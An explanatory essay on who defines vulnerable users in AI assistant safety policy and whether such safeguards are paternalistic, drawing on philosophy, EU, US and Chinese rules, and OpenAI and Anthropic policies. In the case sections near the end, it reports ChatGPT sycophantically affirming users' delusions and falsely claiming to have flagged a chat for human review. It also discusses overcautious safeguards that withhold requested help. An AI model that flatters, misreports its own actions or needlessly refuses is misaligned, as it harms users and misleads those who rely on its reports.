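# Who Defines Vulnerable Users in AI Safety Policy, and Whether That Is Paternalistic

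## What vulnerability, protection and paternalism mean here

General-purpose AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini (called assistants here) have safeguards, which are rules and features that change what an assistant does in order to protect the person using it. Some safeguards apply to everyone, while others are specifically for vulnerable users, the people whom a law, a company or a safety evaluator treats as more likely than others to come to harm. Disabled adults are often put in this category, as are neurodivergent adults, whose minds work differently from most people's, as in autism, ADHD or dyslexia. People disagree about who should define the category and whether protecting adults in this way without asking them is paternalistic.

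### A message at night

Suppose an autistic adult has been talking to an assistant about work, and late at night they write, "I can't do this any more." They mean the job, but the message is ambiguous, and the assistant could respond in at least five ways.

It could answer the work question with advice, such as how to ask for different hours or resign. This takes the words at face value and assumes that the user would have mentioned anything worse. OpenAI does not want its models to rely on that assumption. In *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*, the company set a goal for them to pay closer attention to indirect signals of suicide risk.

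It could ask what the user means. Asking assumes only that the user is able to explain at that hour and will answer honestly.

It could show a crisis line, as ChatGPT does with a "Help is available" message that gives the US 988 lifeline number. The assumption is that showing the number unnecessarily does little harm compared with missing an emergency.

A chatbot could pass the message to a more cautious model. In September 2025 Nick Turley, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT, announced a test of a system that would do this for "sensitive and emotional topics", one message at a time (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). ChatGPT would name the active model if the user asked, but The Decoder reported that users otherwise got no notice. A month later OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) described the same kind of routing for conversations with signs of acute distress. A company that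 switches models without telling the user assumes that the user needs different handling and does not need to know about it.

Or it could alert a contact. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets an adult nominate another adult, who must accept the role within a week. If automated monitoring detects a serious safety concern about self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. A small team of trained people then reviews the case, usually aiming to finish within an hour, before the contact receives a brief notification that includes none of the conversation. Notifying a contact assumes that the danger is real and that another person ought to know. OpenAI concedes that a notification may not always match what the user is going through.

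The user's earlier messages also affect the choice. According to OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), a request that looks ordinary by itself can mean something different after signs of distress. In rare high-risk cases, OpenAI also uses a model to write short "safety summaries" that carry such signs from one conversation to the next for a limited time. So the same six words could get career advice one week and a crisis line another. The user's autism may matter too, if the assistant knows of it through disclosure, meaning that the user has told it about a diagnosis or trait. A designer could treat that disclosure as a reason for more caution, or just as a reason to ask a plainer question.

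### Which of these responses are paternalistic

The classic objection to protecting adults from themselves comes from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill held that society may use power over a person against their will only to stop them from harming somebody else, and that the person's "own good, either physical or moral" was not reason enough. He accepted trying to reason with, persuade or even entreat the person, but not compelling or punishing them.

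The philosopher Gerald Dworkin, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, offers a more exact definition. X acts paternalistically towards Y by doing, or omitting to do, some thing Z when

- Z interferes with Y's liberty or autonomy,
- Y has not consented, and
- X's only reason is a belief that Z will make Y better off or otherwise serve Y's interests, values or good.

Answering the work question and asking what the user means interfere with nothing, so neither is paternalistic. A crisis line printed under a full answer resembles the warning label on a cigarette packet, which in Dworkin's view doesn't limit the smoker's liberty. The case is harder if the crisis line replaces the answer, because Dworkin counts withholding information as interference when the person has a right to it. He discusses a similar puzzle in which a father who doubts a child's ability to manage money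 leaves that child's share to a sibling, with instructions to use it for the child's benefit. The child had no legal claim on the money, so it is difficult to say what liberty the father has limited. Users similarly have no obvious claim on a particular answer, such as career advice, or on a particular model.

Nir Ben-Moshe's *Internal and External Paternalism* uses a broader definition, which probably fits assistants better. It covers interference with a person's decision-making as well as their liberty, and acts that are indifferent to the person's values as well as acts against their will. Switching models without telling the user would meet this definition whenever the second model steers the user's decision in a way the first would not have. It would also meet Dworkin's consent condition, since a user who doesn't know about the switch has neither agreed to it nor refused it.

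Because the user chooses the contact beforehand and can remove them at any time, OpenAI's contact alerts are not paternalistic on Dworkin's definition, even though alerting a contact looks like the most drastic of the five responses. Sending the same message to a relative whom the user never nominated would clearly be paternalistic.

A company may switch models partly to protect the user and partly to avoid being sued. Dworkin leaves open whether the word "only" is too strong for such mixed cases, and the user gets the same treatment whatever the motive.

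### Soft and hard paternalism

Soft paternalism overrides only choices that are uninformed or involuntary, while hard paternalism can also override informed, voluntary ones. The usual example is from the last chapter of *On Liberty*, in which someone starts to cross an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn them. Mill lets a bystander seize them, because liberty means doing what one wants and this person does not want to fall into the river. If the bridge is merely risky, Mill allows only a warning, unless the person is a child, delirious, or too agitated or absorbed to reflect.

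Joel Feinberg, the philosopher who did most to develop soft paternalism, turned this into a rule, which *Mill versus Paternalism* (Arneson, 1980) quotes. Under this rule, the state may prevent self-regarding harm only when the conduct is substantially nonvoluntary, or when a temporary intervention is necessary to find out whether it is. If the walker knows the bridge is unsafe and wants to cross anyway, a soft paternalist must let them cross, while a hard paternalist may sometimes still stop them.

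For the night message, soft paternalism requires only a direct question, such as "Do you mean the job, or are you thinking about suicide?" This serves the same purpose as the hand on the walker's arm. The comparison is imperfect because the walker lacks a fact that the bystander has, whereas here the assistant is the one who doesn't know what the user meant. Suppose the user replies that they intend to resign tomorrow with no other job lined up, have savings for four months, and would like help with the letter. A soft paternalist would help, perhaps after mentioning the notice period. An assistant that declined to write the letter and suggested a good night's sleep would be applying hard paternalism.

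Much then depends on what makes a choice nonvoluntary. *Liberty-Limiting Principles and Justifications for Law*, a set of teaching notes on Feinberg, lists misinformation, neurosis, clouded judgment, and risks so unreasonable that one may presume the person is not choosing freely. The inquiry is meant to establish whether the choice is voluntary, not whether it is wise. Exhaustion at midnight might qualify as clouded judgment, but autism is a lasting trait, and nothing on the list describes it. A safeguard that triggers on the diagnosis alone therefore treats a lasting trait as a passing loss of judgment, and skips the check on this particular person's choice that soft paternalism requires. It works as hard paternalism for every autistic user who was choosing freely, though its designers may well think of it as soft.

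### How a paternalistic safeguard can be justified

Dworkin's definition of paternalism leaves open whether a paternalistic safeguard is wrong. He gives several grounds on which one might be right. The simplest is that it does more good than harm. Another is that restricting a person now can protect their autonomy later, which is roughly why Mill refused to let people sell themselves into slavery. A third is that people would agree to the safeguard if they were well informed. Since everyone knows that depression could affect them, everyone might accept a brief intervention against suicide, long enough to find out whether they are depressed and to try to treat it.

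There is some evidence of actual agreement of this kind. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs the suicide prevention charity Now Matters Now, held focus groups in 2026 with people who live with suicidal thoughts or have survived attempts. She said in NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) that they liked the idea of naming a contact in advance, "while they were thinking clearly". Their views are better evidence than a philosopher's guess about what people would accept. But the participants came from peer support groups and already knew what human contact could do for them. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, told NPR that people who have never spoken of such thoughts may be more reluctant to sign up. The finding also applies only to those autistic users who live with suicidal thoughts or have survived attempts.

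Some rules are hard paternalism in form but still easy to defend. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refuse to give instructions for suicide, and its announcement mentions no exception for a user who has thought the matter through. The rule is easy to defend because death is irreversible and an assistant cannot reliably tell from text whether such a choice is voluntary. Hard paternalism also has serious defenders in medical ethics. Pope's survey of the literature quotes Tom Beauchamp and James Childress as holding that "beneficence does sometimes provide good reasons for justifiably restricting autonomous actions".

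*Paternalism* (Arneson, 1998) divides the arguments against paternalism into two kinds. The first is practical and holds that a policy of permitting paternalism does more harm than good in the long run. The second appeals to a right of autonomy that paternalism violates even when it works. Mill's complaint about limiting the number of pubs combines the two, since such a limit inconveniences every drinker because some would drink too much, and it treats working people as children. The same complaint applies to false alarms, in which a safeguard triggers although the user was in no danger. One needless crisis message matters little compared with saving a life, but a safeguard that misreads the same person every week, and each time withholds the help they asked for, is harder to excuse. The practical argument therefore depends on how often false alarms happen and how many people the safeguard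 helps.

Counting will not settle every question, though, because a protected person can be safer and still worse off if part of a good life is being treated as someone who makes their own decisions.

### Dignity of risk

Disability advocates call that idea the dignity of risk. Perske (1972), in *The Dignity of Risk and the Mentally Retarded*, argued that being allowed to take reasonable risks is part of being treated as an adult, and that there can be "a dehumanizing indignity in safety". (The title uses the ordinary term of its time for people with intellectual disabilities.) Robert Perske directed a disability association in Omaha, Nebraska, and had travelled to Sweden and Denmark to see how services there worked. In Stockholm, youth clubs took members to parts of the city they had never visited and left them to find their own way home. In Örebro, deaf men with intellectual disabilities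 ran heavy lathes. Their foreman explained that other workers can hear when a machine is about to break, so he had taught these men to watch for it.

The article reports observations from a study tour and has no injury figures. Perske admits he is guessing when he suggests that the workers stayed safe because their foremen expected them to. His claim is narrower than the slogan it became. He wanted people to have a "fair and prudent" share of risk, in proportion to their abilities, and he thought protective impulses could help at the right time. His argument supports helping the user who sent the night message with the resignation letter, since adults often leave jobs rashly and live with the results. It gives much less guidance if the message was about suicide.

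### Where the difficulty lies: two models of disability

Whether extra caution towards an autistic user seems natural depends partly on how one understands disability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability* contrasts two models. The medical model attributes disabled people's disadvantages to pathological states of their bodies and minds. The social model attributes them to the relation between people and their surroundings, including buildings, institutions and habits that exclude people with certain characteristics. The Union of the Physically Impaired Against Segregation, a British group, gave the social model its best-known form in 1976. It called the bodily condition "impairment" and used "disability" only for the disadvantage that society adds.

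That statement covered only physical impairments, and activists and scholars have long pushed to widen it. Neurodivergence fits most easily into a version of the social model that the encyclopedia calls human variation, in which problems come from a mismatch between a person's traits and an environment designed for other people. Behind much of that mismatch is the belief that all brains should function in the same way, which *Definition drives design* (Newman-Griffis, Rauchberg and colleagues, 2022) calls "assumed neurotypicality".

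On a medical reading of the night message, autism is a risk factor within the user, and the sensible response is to handle the user with more care. A social reading focuses instead on the office that wore them out, and on an assistant whose designers may have tuned it to the way most people express distress. Neither reading is complete. Critics of the strong social model say it understates what impairments themselves do to people, and others doubt that the biological and the social can be separated at all. Dyslexia illustrates this doubt, since the social environment appears to help determine whether it counts as an impairment.

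Neither model implies a particular policy. Someone who holds the social model can still want a crisis line on the screen. But in practice, the choice of model affects what designers look for. Newman-Griffis and colleagues examined how an AI system would use the same medical records under different definitions of disability. A medical definition leads designers to extract diagnoses and impairments, while a social one leads them to extract functional limitations and barriers in the environment. Designers who base a safeguard on diagnoses and impairments will tend to locate the problem in the user.

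Defining "vulnerable" involves a similar choice. In law, the word usually refers to a group, such as children, migrants or disabled people. It can also refer to a situation, so that a person with excellent digital skills becomes vulnerable for a while after a traumatic event. Or it can refer to a condition that everyone shares, as the legal theorist Martha Fineman argues. *Vulnerability* (Ranchordas and Beck, 2025) reviews these positions and grants that group labels are practical for policymakers, but warns that they stigmatize people and miss many who need protection.

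### Being good for people and giving them a say

Arguments about safeguards often conflate whether a safeguard is good for the people it covers with whether those people had a say in it. The answers can differ. For Trusted Contact, OpenAI credits a network of more than 260 physicians in 60 countries, a council of experts on well-being, and the American Psychological Association. People who have lived with suicidal thoughts are not among the groups it credits. Yet participants in Whiteside's focus groups wanted a similar feature, so the clinicians seem to have arrived at something that at least some of the people concerned would have requested.

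A safeguard can be paternalistic even if members of the group it protects chose it. A panel of autistic adults might vote for automatic crisis messages, and an autistic user who dislikes them would still receive one without having consented. Paternalism concerns the individual's consent, which a panel cannot give on their behalf. Mill made the same point about democracies, where so-called self-government is the rule "of each by all the rest". A vote by members of the affected group makes a safeguard more legitimate, and probably better informed about false alarms, but anyone outvoted is still owed a reason for having it imposed on them.

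The people affected can also have more or less of a say. In consultation they give opinions and someone else decides, while in co-design they share the decisions. Newman-Griffis and colleagues complain that AI developers mostly just consult, collecting outside feedback when they could have collaborated from the first idea onwards. A company is consulting autistic users if it shows them a finished crisis message and asks for comments on the wording. It starts to co-design with them when they can also decide that the message should not appear.

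## Who decides today which users count as vulnerable

Lawmakers and companies currently have the power to decide that a crisis message should not appear. Parliaments and regulators set legal duties, companies write the documents that guide their assistants' training, and safety evaluators test the assistants with invented profiles of vulnerable users. Their criteria for vulnerability differ a lot. EU law lists disability as a source of vulnerability, US state laws focus mainly on age and signs of crisis, China's rules sort users by age, and OpenAI and Anthropic leave much of the judgement to the model.

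### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, which the European Parliament and the Council adopted in 2024, bans a few uses of AI outright. One of them is exploiting people's vulnerabilities. The current wording of Article 5(1)(b) appears in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the Act with the July 2026 amendments marked. The ban applies when

- an AI system exploits a vulnerability that a person or group has because of age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation",
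- the aim or the effect is to materially distort that person's behaviour, and
- the distortion causes significant harm to them or to someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

Suppose a company noticed that some autistic users take an assistant's statements literally, and tuned the assistant to tell them it would suffer if they cancelled their subscriptions. If some of them went into debt to keep paying, the company would probably have broken the ban. A clumsy crisis message clearly would not break it.

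The ban limits companies but does not require them to find out who is disabled or to treat disabled users more cautiously, so the autistic user who wrote the night message would notice no difference. The ban is at most soft paternalism, because a person a company is manipulating is not choosing freely.

The Act does not include vulnerability among its 68 defined terms, although Oxford University Press' *Human vulnerability in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* counts 16 references to the idea in the adopted text. Disability is clearer, because the Act uses a definition from an EU directive on accessibility. That definition combines long-term impairments with the barriers that limit a person's equal participation in society, drawing on both the medical and the social model. It clearly covers autism, and probably ADHD and dyslexia, but not a week of exhaustion. The same article notes that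 the ban also seems to leave out gamblers, employees, patients without disabilities and victims of gender-based violence, unless courts read "social situation" broadly.

Under Article 7(2)(h), by contrast, vulnerability depends on a person's relationship with whoever deploys the AI system. When the European Commission considers adding to the list of high-risk uses of AI, which face stricter rules, it must consider whether the people affected are in a vulnerable position towards the deployer, "in particular due to status, authority, knowledge, economic or social circumstances, or age". Disability is not among these factors, although "in particular" leaves room for others. An office worker is in a vulnerable position towards an employer that uses AI to rate staff, whether or not the worker is autistic.

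Several other provisions mention vulnerable people or bear on them:

- Under Article 9(9), providers of high-risk systems must consider the likely effects on under-18s and, "as appropriate, other vulnerable groups".
- Article 27 requires some organisations that deploy high-risk systems to assess the effects on fundamental rights, including the risks to the groups affected.
- Article 60 requires appropriate protection for people who take part in real-world tests and are vulnerable because of age or disability.
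- Article 79(2) tells market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that police AI products, to pay particular attention to risks to vulnerable groups.
- Article 95 encourages voluntary codes of conduct that cover effects on vulnerable people. (Some early commentary gives this article's number as 90.)

The ban on exploitation has applied since February 2025. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties, including those in Articles 9 and 27, to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attribute the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities.

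Even when these duties apply, most will not cover an assistant that gives career advice. Chatbots normally have only lighter transparency duties, such as telling people they are talking to an AI, unless someone uses them for a high-risk purpose. The Act therefore deals with vulnerability mainly in rules that seldom apply to assistants.

Article 4a, added by the July amendments, lets providers of any AI system use sensitive personal data, which would normally include a diagnosis, to find and correct biases. The use must be strictly necessary, and the biases must be ones that could affect health, safety or rights or lead to discrimination. A company could use diagnoses to check whether its crisis safeguard misfires more often for autistic users, but it would have to restrict access to the data and delete it afterwards. The article doesn't require companies to run such a check.

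### What disabled people's organisations obtained in Europe

Disabled people took part in the debate over the AI Act. The European Disability Forum, which is run by disabled people and their families and brings together representative organisations from across Europe, campaigned on the law with a coalition of digital rights groups. *AI Act and disability-centred policy*, written shortly before the Act was finished, reports that the Forum and others asked for more attention to disability-specific cases and vocabulary, for fairness and explainability, and for bans on certain systems.

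The clearest gain was accessibility. Noori (2025), the Forum's AI policy officer, explains in a guide that Article 16(l) requires high-risk systems to be accessible to disabled people, and that developers must apply universal design from the start. Recital 80 ties this duty to the UN disability convention. People also have a right to an explanation when a high-risk system contributes to a decision that seriously affects them.

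However, these gains don't cover most assistants. Noori lists accessibility in general-purpose and minimal-risk AI among the Act's shortcomings, along with the decision to base the law on risks instead of rights. The Forum could argue its case, but Parliament and the Council decided, so the Forum was consulted, in this report's sense of the word.

These demands also mostly concern a different problem from the one crisis safeguards address. A disabled person who wants to use a hiring system and get a fair result is asking for access and equal treatment. Neither request helps a company decide when to override what that person asks for.

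The Act does not label individual users as vulnerable, so they have no label to contest. Anyone who believes that a company has broken the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority. Noori suggests that disability organisations collect testimonies about systems that do not work and pass them to the authorities. An autistic user who keeps getting crisis messages by mistake would struggle to make such a complaint, because it is not obvious which rule the company has broken.

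### American states

According to *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026), eleven US states had passed chatbot laws by June 2026: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, New York, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington. Arizona's legislature passed a similar bill, but MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) reports that the governor vetoed it. Oregon's and Washington's laws take effect in January 2027, and Idaho's and Nebraska's in July 2027.

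Many of these laws are about companion chatbots, which people use for company or emotional support. It is not always clear whether a general-purpose assistant counts as one. MultiState's *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation* criticises the Oregon and Washington laws for not clearly separating companion chatbots from customer service bots. Classifying an assistant is even harder when the same person uses it for both spreadsheets and comfort.

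California's SB 243 sorts users by age, as these laws typically do. Epstein Becker Green's *Novel AI Laws Target Companion AI and Mental Health* explains that operators must have a protocol to stop the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referrals to crisis services, and operators must publish its details. Adults also get a notice that the chatbot is an AI. Minors get further protections, and Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* describes SB 243 as the first such law to include any.

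Under state chatbot laws, users count as vulnerable because of their age or what they write. Washington's law also covers messages that show signs of an eating disorder. Neither California's law nor New York's earlier one lists disabled or older adults as a group. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West* presents the California, Oregon and Washington laws together as a framework for how chatbots deal with minors.

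When the autistic user writes "I can't do this any more", the words might therefore trigger a crisis referral, but the diagnosis would not. This avoids treating autism as a permanent loss of judgement. It does not guarantee equal treatment, because the result depends on how well the operator's system interprets that person's way of writing.

State legislatures pass such bills through ordinary public procedures. Disability groups can testify but have no special role. SB 243 lets people sue if a violation of the law injures them, but someone shown a crisis line they did not need would have little to sue over, since showing one needlessly does not violate the law. The legal pressure on companies is therefore mostly to show more crisis messages.

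### China

China's rules come from the executive. In April 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China and four other government bodies issued interim measures on "human-like interaction services", and these took effect on 15 July. The measures cover services that imitate a person's character and way of communicating to offer continuing emotional interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that work assistants, question-answering tools and educational services are exempt if they involve no such interaction. An assistant that only helps a user write a resignation letter would be exempt, for example, but one that talks with the user every night about being miserable at work might not be.

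In City-Yuwa's Japanese translation of the measures (2026), minors and older people each have their own article. Providers may not offer minors virtual relatives or partners, and they need a parent's consent to offer other such services to children under 14. For older people, providers must give guidance on healthy use, display risk warnings prominently and respond promptly to requests for help. No article covers disabled people. The closest is a line about expanding the market, which encourages companies to develop services supporting "particular groups".

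The final rules for older people are fairly mild, but the draft was stricter. It would have barred providers from simulating an older user's relatives, so an older widow could not have talked to an imitation of her husband even if she understood what it was. That ban, which is not in the final text, would have been hard paternalism based on age. The Cyberspace Administration of China's draft of the measures (2025) was open to comments from anyone by email or post until 25 January 2026, though it would be a guess to say that comments from older people changed the text.

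The provisions that apply to every adult go further. Providers must require users to supply their age and the details of a guardian or emergency contact when they register. If a user shows extreme mood swings, the service must produce calming content and encourage them to seek help. If the provider finds clear signs of suicide or self-harm, or finds that the user is suffering a major financial loss, it must intervene and promptly get in touch with the guardian or emergency contact. The article has no exception for adults who object.

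In China, if an adult tells a companion app about a disastrous investment, the app could alert their brother. The adult supplied the brother's number, but only because they could not register without it, which is a weak form of consent. OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature also alerts a contact, but it is optional and covers only self-harm.

All users can complain, and providers have to publish deadlines and reply with a result. Users whom a provider has identified as minors also get a dedicated appeal channel. An adult whom the software flags as distressed has only the general complaints process, which cannot undo a call already made to a relative.

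The Chinese scholars Dong and Wang (2026) argue in *Precise Regulation in the Field of AI Anthropomorphic Interactive Services* that the measures protect too few people, because sorting users by age alone overlooks disabled people and those with mental health problems. They contrast this with Vietnam's AI law, which lists disabled people and people without legal capacity among the groups whose weaknesses AI may not exploit. They propose that providers guide users with intellectual disabilities or mental health problems to name a contact, and get that contact's consent before offering these users emotional companionship. Users would also take a risk assessment before turning on highly immersive features, and higher-risk users could lose access to some of them.

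Dong and Wang do not want the assessments to label people, and they say the contact should support the user's decision without restricting access to the service. Under their proposal, users could challenge a result, submit new medical evidence and ask for human review, which is a better appeals process than any current rule gives adults whom a system classifies as vulnerable. But their draft clause requires the contact's consent, so a contact could restrict access by refusing consent. This would turn a supporter into a proxy who decides in the user's place. The clause would also apply to everyone in the group, including people who fully understand what a companion chatbot is.

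### OpenAI

OpenAI's own staff write the Model Spec, a public document that sets out how the company wants its models to behave. Its stated starting point is opposed to paternalism. According to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, models should "empower users to make their own best decisions" and avoid steering people with an agenda. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* justifies this by arguing that if models chose which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, OpenAI would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

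That is a good argument against imposing a company's values on everyone, but it does not settle the case of the night message. Showing a crisis line to a person who may be suicidal is not judging morality in any broad sense. For such cases, OpenAI relies on signs of distress in the conversation, which can change the answer or bring up a crisis line.

In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which announced the change, makes faithfulness to human intent the foundation, within boundaries that OpenAI sets, and drops much of the older guidance on style. It argues that more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. The night message is one such situation. Human agency favours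 helping with the resignation, care favours checking on the user, and a short question about what they meant would serve both. If the user says they mean the job and the model still has doubts, the two values conflict, and the model decides during the conversation whether the user counts as vulnerable.

Age is the only fixed category. In December 2025, OpenAI added principles for under-18s after previewing them with the American Psychological Association. The principles put teenagers' safety first, even when it conflicts with other goals such as intellectual freedom, and direct teenagers towards offline support. ChatGPT estimates users' ages, and if it mistakes an adult for a teenager, the adult can verify their age to get the adult version back. If it mistakes an adult for someone in crisis, the adult can correct it in conversation or send feedback, but neither leads to a formal decision.

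The difference in remedies is understandable, because users can prove their age with an identity document but have no comparable way to prove that they are all right. Still, the judgement about whether a user is all right is the less certain of the two, and users have a weaker remedy when it is wrong.

### Anthropic

Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Company staff wrote it and sought comments from outside experts and earlier Claude models. The constitution treats the vulnerability of the people involved as one factor to weigh when a request could cause harm, along with how likely, severe and reversible the harm is and whether the person at risk has consented. It does not list vulnerable groups.

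When someone asks about a legal activity that endangers only them, the constitution tells Claude to weigh their welfare against their autonomy, and generally to err on the side of autonomy. This is close to Mill's position, though "generally" allows exceptions. The constitution also warns against condescension about people's ability to handle information or make their own decisions.

Another passage suggests how Claude might still take vulnerability into account. Because many people send Claude similar messages, it should imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message and choose the response that works best across that group. For "I can't do this any more", the group includes people who are tired of their jobs and people who are thinking about suicide. The best policy may well be to ask what the user means. But if autistic users are a small part of the group and express themselves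 differently, the policy that is best on average could still be wrong for most of them. A user can reduce this problem by giving context, which may mean disclosing a diagnosis.

The constitution gives users some control by letting them ask Claude to stop suggesting professional help when they discuss personal struggles, as long as there are no signs of risk. An autistic user who is tired of being told to see a therapist could make this request. But Claude decides whether there are signs of risk, and the user may be complaining because Claude misread those signs.

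### Who advises the companies

OpenAI named eight members when it announced its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI in October 2025:

- David Bickham, of the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital
- Mathilde Cerioli, of everyone.AI, a non-profit that studies AI and children
- Munmun De Choudhury, a computing professor at Georgia Tech
- Tracy Dennis-Tiwary, a psychology professor at Hunter College
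- Sara Johansen, a Stanford psychiatrist
- David Mohr, who directs a centre for behavioural intervention technologies at Northwestern University
- Andrew Przybylski, who studies technology and behaviour at Oxford
- Robert Ross, a former head of the California Endowment, a health foundation

The announcement did not list any of the eight as representing a disabled people's organisation. Some may be disabled or neurodivergent themselves, which their job titles would not show, but that would not give them a mandate to speak for other disabled people. The list is also weighted towards children and mental health, which makes sense given the lawsuits and public concern OpenAI faced in 2025. But the autistic adult with a work problem has no obvious advocate in the group.

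OpenAI describes its larger physician network by size and by the number of countries its members come from, so it is harder to judge whether disabled people's organisations had any part in choosing those members.

Anthropic has taken advice on suicide-related conversations from the International Association for Suicide Prevention, which convened clinicians, researchers and people who have experienced suicidal thoughts. Such a panel comes closer to hearing from the people affected than one of professionals alone. But having lived through a suicidal crisis does not make someone an authority on how autistic people write when they are merely exhausted, and Anthropic still makes the final decision.

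### The rules compared

| Rule-maker | Who wrote the rule | Criterion | What changes for an adult user | Who was consulted | Can the user contest it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, ban on exploitation | Parliament and Council | Age, disability, or social or economic situation | Little that they would notice; companies may not exploit them | Disabled people's organisations, among others | No individual label; complaint to an authority |
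| EU, high-risk duties | Parliament and Council | Mostly undefined "vulnerable groups"; power imbalance when the list grows | Checks on systems used in hiring, credit and similar areas, from December 2027 | As above | Complaint, and explanation of some decisions |
| California, SB 243 | State legislature | Age and signs of suicidal thoughts | AI notice and crisis referral | Ordinary legislative process | Lawsuit over a violation, which a false alarm is not |
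| China, interim measures | Five government bodies | Age, and signs of crisis or major financial loss | Compulsory emergency contact, whom the provider may have to alert | Open call for comments | General complaints process; dedicated appeal only for people identified as minors |
| OpenAI | Company staff | Age and signs of distress | Changed answers or a crisis line | Physicians, a council of eight experts, psychologists' association | Yes for age; only feedback for distress |
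| Anthropic | Company staff | Model's judgement of the person and context | More or less caution; autonomy generally favoured | Outside experts, including some with experience of suicidal thoughts | Partly, by asking Claude to stop suggesting professional help |

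## The case for protection set by experts and lawmakers

Under all of these rules, users have little say in whether they count as vulnerable. Many clinicians, lawyers and campaigners think that matters less than leaving people unprotected. Across their articles and court filings, they make an argument with four premises. Some harms are too grave for any later correction to undo. People in crisis may not be choosing freely, so going along with their choices does not necessarily respect them. Companies profit when people keep talking, which gives them a reason to leave safeguards weak. Consultation takes time, and more people get hurt in the meantime.

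Clinicians who argue this way don't see themselves as being in charge. In August 2025, Psychiatric Times accused chatbot companies of excluding mental health professionals from the training of their bots, fighting regulation, and failing to identify and protect "the patients most vulnerable to harm". OpenAI has since appointed its expert council and enlisted its physicians, which addresses part of the complaint. However, the word "patients" doesn't describe most people who use an assistant.

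### Two documented crises

Jacob Irwin is an autistic cybersecurity worker from Wisconsin who had no psychiatric history. The following allegations come from the amended complaint in his lawsuit, Tech Justice Law Project's *Jacob Lee Irwin v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025). He had used ChatGPT for work since 2023 without trouble. In April 2025 he began discussing physics with it, and it praised nearly everything he proposed. By the middle of May he believed he had found a way to travel faster than light, and he sent it 1,460 messages over two days that month. ChatGPT told him "You built something real" when he said he could hardly believe he had made such a discovery.

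His mother took him to an emergency room on 26 May. He agreed to enter a psychiatric unit, then signed himself out within a day against medical advice. On 28 May he was committed involuntarily. He spent 63 days in hospital between May and August, and he lost his home. A psychiatrist diagnosed brief psychotic disorder, "likely driven by AI and chatbot interactions".

Allan Brooks's case is better documented because Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who was outside the dispute, read the whole conversation of more than a million words with Brooks's permission. Adler (2025) reports in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* that ChatGPT convinced Brooks that the fate of the world was in his hands. When Brooks realised what had happened and wanted to report it, ChatGPT told him that it had flagged the conversation for human review. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT had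 no ability to do this.

Adler also ran the transcript through classifiers, automated tests that OpenAI had developed with MIT and made public. Futurism reported that more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks showed "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% affirmed that he was unique. Brooks had no history of mental illness. According to Fortune (2025), he stopped believing the delusion after about three weeks, with help from Google's Gemini.

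Two cases cannot show how common such crises are, and both involve GPT-4o, a model from 2024, as it behaved in the spring of 2025. The best available figures on how common they are come from OpenAI itself, in October 2025. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* reports that 0.07% of weekly users showed signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% expressed suicidal intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. Georgetown Law (2025) objected that OpenAI neither explained why it chose these categories nor described its method in detail. The figures also don't show whether ChatGPT made anyone worse, since people who are already ill use it too. But even if the true numbers were a tenth as large, waiting would risk harm to many people.

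### Whether people in crisis are choosing freely

Irwin's allegations fit Mill's bridge example better than the night message does, because Irwin himself didn't know that his theory was false. Misinformation and clouded judgement are both on Feinberg's list. Irwin had allegedly gone days without sleep, and a chatbot had told him that his paper held up "shockingly well".

His case also shows a weakness in simply asking people what they mean or whether they are all right. Irwin told hospital staff that he had "found out the truth" and needed to protect it. If an assistant had asked whether he wanted to stop, he would very likely have said no and meant it. A safeguard that always takes the user's word will fail some of the people who most need it. Someone else has to judge whether they need help, and clinicians have the most practice at this.

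However, the clinicians in Irwin's case judged his condition that week. He was just as autistic during the two years he used ChatGPT to write code, plan a family holiday and help organise his sister's baby shower. The lack of sleep, the hundreds of messages a day and the impossible physics were the signs that something had gone wrong. The argument from impaired choice supports a safeguard that responds to signs like these rather than to the diagnosis.

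Irwin had expressed doubt, and he first needed an honest reply that the theory didn't work. That reply also wouldn't have been paternalistic, because it wouldn't have interfered with anything. Stronger measures, such as ending the conversation, would have become an issue only if he had carried on anyway.

### Why not leave it to the companies

Irwin's lawyers say the flattery was meant to keep him talking. Michael Lines, a Californian with bipolar disorder who survived a suicide attempt, makes a more specific accusation in a lawsuit filed in 2026. He had told ChatGPT about his diagnosis and medication. Tech Justice Law, which represents him, alleges in its press release *OpenAI Ignored Internal Research* that the product stored this information and used it to create intimacy and keep him engaged. If that is right, a disclosure that could have protected him put him at greater risk instead.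 The charge is serious, but intent is hard to prove, because a memory feature that personalises everybody's conversations could have had this effect without anyone at OpenAI aiming it at people who were ill.

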